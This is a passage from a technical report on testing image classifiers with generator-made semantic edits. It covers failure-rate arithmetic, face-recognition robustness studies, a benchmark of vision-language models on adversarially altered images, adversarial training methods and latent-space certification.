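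The reconstructions show how much of the label loss comes from the edit. If raters recognise the original label in 97% of the reconstructions but only 80% of the edited images that the classifier got wrong, the generator and the raters' mistakes account for about 3 points of the loss. The other 17 come from the edit and from the search's tendency to select ambiguous images. If raters recognise the label in 95% of the edited images that the classifier got right, most of those 17 points come from the search.

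## Measuring a classifier's failures and training against them

To turn the failures that raters have accepted into a rate, the tester also needs to know how many photographs the search started from and how many failures random edits produce without a search. The numbers in the following example are invented.

A tester encodes 1,000 photographs, and the classifier gets 920 of the unedited reconstructions right. For each of these 920, the tester searches for an edit within fixed limits that changes the classifier's answer. The search succeeds for 300, and raters agree that 210 of those edited images keep their original label. The tester also makes one random edit to each of the 920 reconstructions, within the same limits. In 90 cases, the random edit changes the classifier's answer and raters agree that the image keeps its original label.

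| Rate | Calculation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 32.6% | 300 of 920 | The search changed the answer, rightly or wrongly |
| 22.8% | 210 of 920 | The search found a real failure |
| 9.8% | 90 of 920 | A single random edit caused a real failure |

The 22.8% is a worst-case figure, meaning that at least 22.8% of the photographs have a failure somewhere within the limits. The true share may be higher, because the search may have missed failures on the 620 photographs where it found nothing. For another 90, it stopped at an image that raters rejected. A valid failure may still exist elsewhere for those 90, so the tester should resume the search on them.

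The 9.8% is the chance that an edit drawn at random causes a failure. It approximates the failure rate in use only if the edited images resemble those the camera will capture. If the program draws smile strengths evenly, for example, huge grins are as common as slight smiles. Edits that change the correct label should also be left out of the denominator. If 70 of the random edits did so, 850 fair tests remain and the rate is 10.6%. To find those 70, raters must also label a sample of the edits that did not change the classifier's answer.

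The 13-point gap overstates the search's advantage, because the search tried many images per photograph and the random method tried one. If every random edit had an independent 9.8% chance of causing a failure, three edits per photograph would cause failures on 26.6% of the photographs, more than the search did. Failures usually cluster on certain photographs, so the real gain from extra tries would be smaller. A fair comparison would give both methods the same number of generated images.

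With 920 photographs, the 95% confidence intervals are about 20% to 26% for the search and 8% to 12% for the random edits. These intervals reflect only chance variation in which photographs were chosen, not mistakes by raters or the generator.

### Face recognition within an identity-preserving bound

Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, measured such rates for three face-recognition models. (This is the published version of the 2022 study that the first section cited on smiles.) They edited faces in StyleGAN's $\mathcal{W}$ along five InterFaceGAN directions and gave each attribute a budget $\Lambda_i$, the furthest a code may move along that direction alone: 0.5 for pose, age and glasses, 0.2 for gender and 0.8 for smile. The strengths $\lambda_i$ of a combined edit had to satisfy

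$$\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left(\frac{\lambda_i}{\Lambda_i}\right)^2\le 1$$

Pérez and colleagues set a separate limit for each attribute, because a step of 0.5 may be harmless for a smile but too much for gender. The limits are their own estimates, made by looking at many generated faces and judging whether each still showed the same person. The permitted codes form an ellipsoid, so an edit can reach the full limit for one attribute, or about 45% of every limit at once.

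They generated 100,000 identities with one image each and attacked 5,000 of them. An attack succeeded if the model matched the edited face to somebody else. They used two search methods. PGD takes ten gradient steps within the bound from each of ten starting points. FAB looks for the smallest edit that changes the answer, wherever it lies. The counts for PGD in the table follow from the accuracies:

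| Model | Accuracy under PGD | Failures found by PGD | Failures found by FAB within the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 84.9% | about 755 | 3 |
| FaceNet trained on CASIA-WebFace | 76.9% | about 1,155 | 10 |
| FaceNet trained on VGGFace2 | 71.0% | about 1,450 | 13 |

These results show why a search that finds no failure doesn't prove that none exists. A tester who ran only FAB would report that 0.06% of faces have a failure within ArcFace's bound, when the true share is at least 15%. FAB fooled the models on all 5,000 faces, but its edits were on average 2.4 to 3.2 times as large as the bound allows. To save computation, it targeted only ten other identities per face, which may explain why it missed so many failures within the bound. PGD may have missed some too. A fine sweep of one attribute, however, is informative even when it finds no failure.

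The failure rate also depends on the size of the bound and the number of stored identities, so it means very little unless both are reported. ArcFace's accuracy under attack was 98.3% with the bound at a quarter of its original size and 4.1% with it at eight times the original size, although by then many edited faces may show a different person. Accuracy fell from around 85% with 5,000 stored identities to around 70% with a million, since a larger database contains more lookalikes.

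To see which attributes caused the failures, they compared the share of the permitted edit that PGD used on each. Glasses ranked first for all three models, and smile and gender ranked last. The result is plausible, since people also find it harder to recognise someone who has put on or taken off glasses. But InterFaceGAN's glasses direction tends to change other attributes too, which may account for some of its effect. The ranking also depends on the edit budgets.

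The test was easier than real face recognition in one respect, because the search presumably edited the stored image itself. In real use, the stored photograph and the new one already differ in lighting, camera and age.

### A test of recent vision-language models

*REDPHYS* (Lou, Zheng and Zhao, 2026) tested 13 vision-language models, including Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-4.1-Mini and Kimi-K2.5, on 832 questions about physical scenes such as traffic and robot arms. The attacks used other models to prepare each image, then submitted it once to the model being tested. Two of the attacks are related to the methods in this report. AdvDiffVLM generates images in the latent space of a diffusion model, and AdvEDM edits an image to steer a model's attention towards a chosen region. As a baseline, the researchers blended each image with another one, without optimisation.

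| Images | Average over 13 models |
|---|---|
| Unaltered (error rate) | 32.9% |
| AdvEDM (attack success) | 42.7% |
| Simple blending (attack success) | 44.8% |
| AdvDiffVLM (attack success) | 47.0% |

The success rates apparently include questions that the models get wrong even without an attack, because the weakest attack in the benchmark, a localised patch, scored 33.0%, almost exactly the error rate on unaltered images. If so, AdvEDM's edits account for about 10 points of its 42.7% success rate, while plain blending raised the error rate by about 12 points. For Gemini-3-Flash, AdvEDM's success rate was 36.5%, against an error rate of 31.5% on unaltered images.

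The results show that recent vision-language models still make more mistakes on altered pictures, and that larger models were not reliably more robust. None of these attacks changes a named attribute, such as pose or expression, by a controlled amount, so the results do not show how adding a smile, for example, affects a model's answers.

### Training on a face with somebody else's colours

One remedy for a classifier that fails on generated edits is to train it on them. Stutz and colleagues found that on-manifold training helped only to the extent that the generator was good, and their generators modeled faces poorly. Later studies used StyleGAN.

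Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, split each face's code into two parts. The coarse layers may affect the label. The fine layers, from 128 by 128 pixels upwards, mainly control colours, and the method assumes that they do not. It trains a classifier as follows:

1. Encode every training photograph.
2. Keep the coarse part of the code and replace the fine part with that of a random generated face.
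3. Adjust the new fine part slightly by gradient ascent to raise the classifier's loss. If the answer is still right, try again with another random face, up to five in all.
4. Train the classifier on the resulting image with the original label.

They tested the method on unedited CelebA photographs. For smile detection, it raised accuracy from 90.22% with ordinary training to 92.29%, which removes about a fifth of the errors. Using random fine layers without the search gave 90.36%. On three other attributes, left unnamed because they are sensitive, the method raised accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points, while random mixing lowered accuracy on one of them by 1.6 points.

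Most of the computation goes into encoding the whole training set and running a search for each image. The method also covers only changes that the fine layers control, so training on new colours does little for a classifier that fails on turned heads. Extending the method to the coarse layers would risk making the labels wrong. In smile detection, for example, editing a coarse layer can change the smile.

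### Training on both kinds of perturbation

Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, trained a ResNet-50 on latent and pixel perturbations together. In the notation of the earlier sections, with $x_i=G(w_i)$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),y_i\big)+\max_{\|\lambda\|_\infty\le\eta}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(G(w_i+\lambda)),y_i\big)\right]$$

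where $\lambda$ is now a free change to the whole code, with limits of $\epsilon=4/255$ and $\eta=0.02$. To make the manifold exactly known, they took about 77,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes, found the closest image that a StyleGAN could make to each, and used these reconstructions as the dataset. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The last column covers the original photographs, which the generator cannot reproduce exactly.

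| Training | Reconstructions | Under pixel attack | Under latent attack | Under fog attack | Original photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 67.21 |
| Pixel perturbations | 73.31 | 38.88 | 7.23 | 19.76 | 71.08 |
| Latent perturbations | 78.10 | 0.25 | 27.53 | 22.39 | 73.88 |
| Both | 77.96 | 37.86 | 20.53 | 31.78 | 74.72 |

Latent training left the classifier with almost no protection against pixel attacks, and pixel training helped only slightly against latent ones. This matches the line example, where repairing one fault left the other in place. Training on both kinds of attack kept most of the benefit of each and did best against adversarial fog, which was not in any classifier's training data. Compared with training only on the attack being tested, it lowered accuracy by 1 point under pixel attack and 7 points under latent attack. It also needs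 two searches for every training image.

Training against a weaker latent attack, with one gradient step instead of five, gave better accuracy on unattacked images (80.77% on the reconstructions and 79.15% on the original photographs). A tester who mainly wants fewer errors on ordinary images may therefore do better with a weaker attack.

The last column is encouraging because the gains extended to photographs outside the generator's range. But every classifier in the table was trained on reconstructions, so the 67.21% partly reflects the move to a different kind of image. A tester would need to compare these results with those of a classifier trained in the ordinary way on the original photographs, which might do better.

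### Training on images made from scratch

In *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021) started from random StyleGAN images, so they didn't need to encode any. They changed the inputs of a few neighbouring layers at a time and kept an image only if it fooled the classifier within ten steps. Longer searches tended to produce unrealistic pictures. Half of the training images were ordinary photographs.

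On LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and churches, accuracy rose from 0% to 78.4% on images from the attack and from 88.9% to 89.5% on unaltered images. The second gain is small enough that it could be due to chance differences between training runs, but accuracy on unaltered images also rose slightly in gender classification, in CIFAR-10, and in finding and outlining objects. Pixel training on LSUN lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 81.2%.

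The method protected less well than specialised training against the attack that each specialist had trained on:

| Training | Unaltered | Pixel attack (PGD) | Spatial distortion | Recolouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN images | 89.5% | 39.4% | 47.8% | 52.3% |
| Pixel perturbations | 81.2% | 56.7% | 5.1% | 37.9% |
| Spatial distortions | 76.3% | 3.1% | 66.0% | 4.1% |
| Recolouring | 88.6% | 7.3% | 0.4% | 60.7% |

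A tester who knows which change makes a classifier fail should train the classifier on that change. If the tester can't predict which change will cause the next failure, varied generated images are more suitable training data.

Label quality probably matters a great deal. In a rating study of scenes, cars and cats, a majority of three raters gave 99.2% of the edited images their intended label. When Poursaeed and colleagues trained classifiers on images made by Song and colleagues' method instead, accuracy on unaltered images fell by 1.1 to 1.4 points, which they attribute to poorer image quality. Wrong labels may also have contributed, because raters had found that roughly one in ten of those images did not match its intended label.

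### After retraining

After retraining a classifier, the tester should search for failures again, because the earlier ones were found by searching against the old network. The tester should also measure accuracy on unedited photographs, on edits to attributes not used in training, and under pixel attacks. As a control, an identical network should be trained on the same number of random edits, as Gowal and colleagues did. Searching with the same generator used for training can overstate the classifier's robustness, because the classifier may have learned that generator's artefacts. A second generator or a set of real photographs gives a fairer test.

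The gain on unaltered images is the best-supported result, since it recurred across these studies, which used different datasets and generators. The networks were a small VGG, a ResNet-50 and an Inception-v3, all convolutional designs from 2016 or earlier. A newer model has usually trained on far more photographs, so it may already have learned much of what the edits would teach it. The published gains justify trying the method on such a model, but they don't predict how much it would help.

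### Learning the set of changes from pairs

All these methods assume that the generator's controls match the changes that matter. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learn the changes directly from pairs of images, such as the same scene under two lamps. A conditional VAE, which takes the original image $x$ as an extra input, learns to turn one into the other. Its decoder $g$ then defines a perturbation set, the collection of all versions of $x$ that count as permitted changes:

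$$S(x)=\{g(z,x):\|z\|_2\le\epsilon\}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a radius in latent space. For a real changed version $\tilde x$ of the image, the generator should meet two conditions:

- **Coverage.** Some code within the radius must produce an image close to $\tilde x$. Otherwise a search would miss a change that really occurs.
- **Likelihood.** A random code must have a good chance of producing something close to $\tilde x$. Otherwise random edits would hardly ever include it in training.

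Wong and Kolter prove that a conditional VAE meets both conditions to a degree that depends on how well it is trained. But neither condition excludes other images from the set. Some codes within the radius may produce changes that never happen in reality or that alter the label, so raters still have to check the results.

Learning the set requires pairs of original and altered images. For CIFAR-10, the researchers applied twelve artificial corruptions, such as fog and blur, to 50,000 photographs. A program can make these pairs, but a tester interested in smiles would need photographs of thousands of people with and without a smile. On corrupted test images, a classifier trained directly on the corrupted photographs scored 87.7%, and one trained on examples found by searching the learned set scored 90.3%. At the largest radius tested, a worst-case search within the set reduced their accuracy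 to 17.8% and 55.6%, respectively.

### What a certificate in latent space guarantees

Because a learned set is a ball of codes, methods that certify pixel perturbations also work on it. Randomised smoothing adds normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the code thousands of times, generates an image each time, and takes a vote among the classifier's answers. If the leading answer has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, the winner of the vote stays the same for every change to the code shorter than

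$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is 0.64. Unlike a search that finds no failures, this result rules out failures within the radius, apart from a small chance of error in estimating the probabilities.

But the guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. Suppose a real photograph of a foggy street differs slightly from every image in $S(x)$. The certificate applies to the nearest generated image, but a classifier that is sensitive to small pixel changes may label the photograph differently. To extend the guarantee to the photograph, the tester would need a second certificate for pixel changes at least as large as the difference between the two images. The guarantee also applies only to the voting procedure, which needs the code and thousands of generated images, and not to the original network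 classifying a single photograph.

Certified radii also tend to be small. With their highest noise level, Wong and Kolter could certify 39.4% of the test images at a radius of 3.9, which covers half of the real corruptions. They could certify none at 10.2, which covers three quarters. Certifying an image at that radius would have required all 10,000 votes to agree.

Pérez and colleagues certified very few faces over the whole identity-preserving region and concluded that stronger attacks could fool the models. The certificates do not support that conclusion, because failing to prove that a model is robust does not show that a successful attack exists. Such proofs are also usually harder for models that, like theirs, were not trained on noisy codes.

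### The generator's range and biases

The main objection to all of these measurements is that they reflect the generator as much as the classifier. Pérez and colleagues acknowledge this in their own study, noting that StyleGAN can add artefacts, that its training photographs are probably biased, and that its editing directions are still entangled. A failure rate can also leave out many of the people whom the generator handles worst. In the invented example, suppose that 100 of the 1,000 photographs show someone in a headscarf and that 40 of the 80 excluded photographs come from this group. The test has then lost 40% of the people with headscarves and about 4% of everyone else, so the 22.8% failure rate is weak evidence of how the classifier performs on people with headscarves.

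A biased generator can still find real failures. If raters accept an image and only the intended attribute changed, the classifier has made a mistake that researchers can investigate, whatever the generator left out. The best evidence comes from the smile detector. Training it on failures found by search cut its errors on unedited photographs by a fifth, while training it on random mixtures hardly helped. That improvement would be hard to explain if the failures were only artefacts.

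A search can make up for a bias in the generator's training data, as long as the generator can still produce the rare images. Gowal and colleagues trained a StyleGAN on coloured digits of which 99.9% were red, then used it to train a simple classifier for digits in red, green and blue. Training with random colours from the generator gave an accuracy of 53.56%. Training with colours found by the search gave 85.00%, almost the same as with an unbiased generator. If the training set had contained no green digits, the search probably could not have found any.

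The reply therefore justifies using a generator to find a classifier's faults, but not to declare the classifier safe or estimate how often it will fail in use.

### When to render or photograph instead

A renderer, which computes pictures from three-dimensional models, is the better choice when the exact size of the change matters. It can turn a head by exactly ten degrees without adding a smile, and the label is known because the program put the object there. Ruiz and colleagues, cited by Pérez and colleagues, searched a simulator's settings for weaknesses in face recognition. However, somebody has to build the models, and rendered faces may look artificial, so the tester should first check that the classifier recognises the unturned head. If a formula can make the change, as it can for rotating a picture, it is a better choice than a renderer.

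Collected photographs are better for estimating how often a classifier fails in use, and for people or objects that the generator reproduces badly. Wong and Kolter compared them with generated images using about a thousand real scenes, each photographed under 25 lightings. The task was to label the material at every point of the picture, and the table shows accuracy:

| Training | Real photographs under varied lighting | Worst lighting found in the learned set |
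|---|---|---|
| One fixed lighting | 37.2% | 14.9% |
| Collected photographs, all lightings | 45.2% | 27.1% |
| Random samples from the learned set | 41.5% | 24.7% |
| Searched samples from the learned set | 41.7% | 35.4% |

Training on real photographs worked best when the classifier was tested on real photographs. Training on samples found by search worked best only in the worst case, where the test used the same generator as the training.

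Photographs are too expensive for a broad search, but they work well for testing a single suspicion. If generated edits suggest that smiles cause failures, the tester can photograph 200 people with and without a smile, under the same light. If the classifier recognises 20 of them only when they aren't smiling, the failure rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 15%. If there are almost no such failures, the generated edits probably changed something besides the smile.
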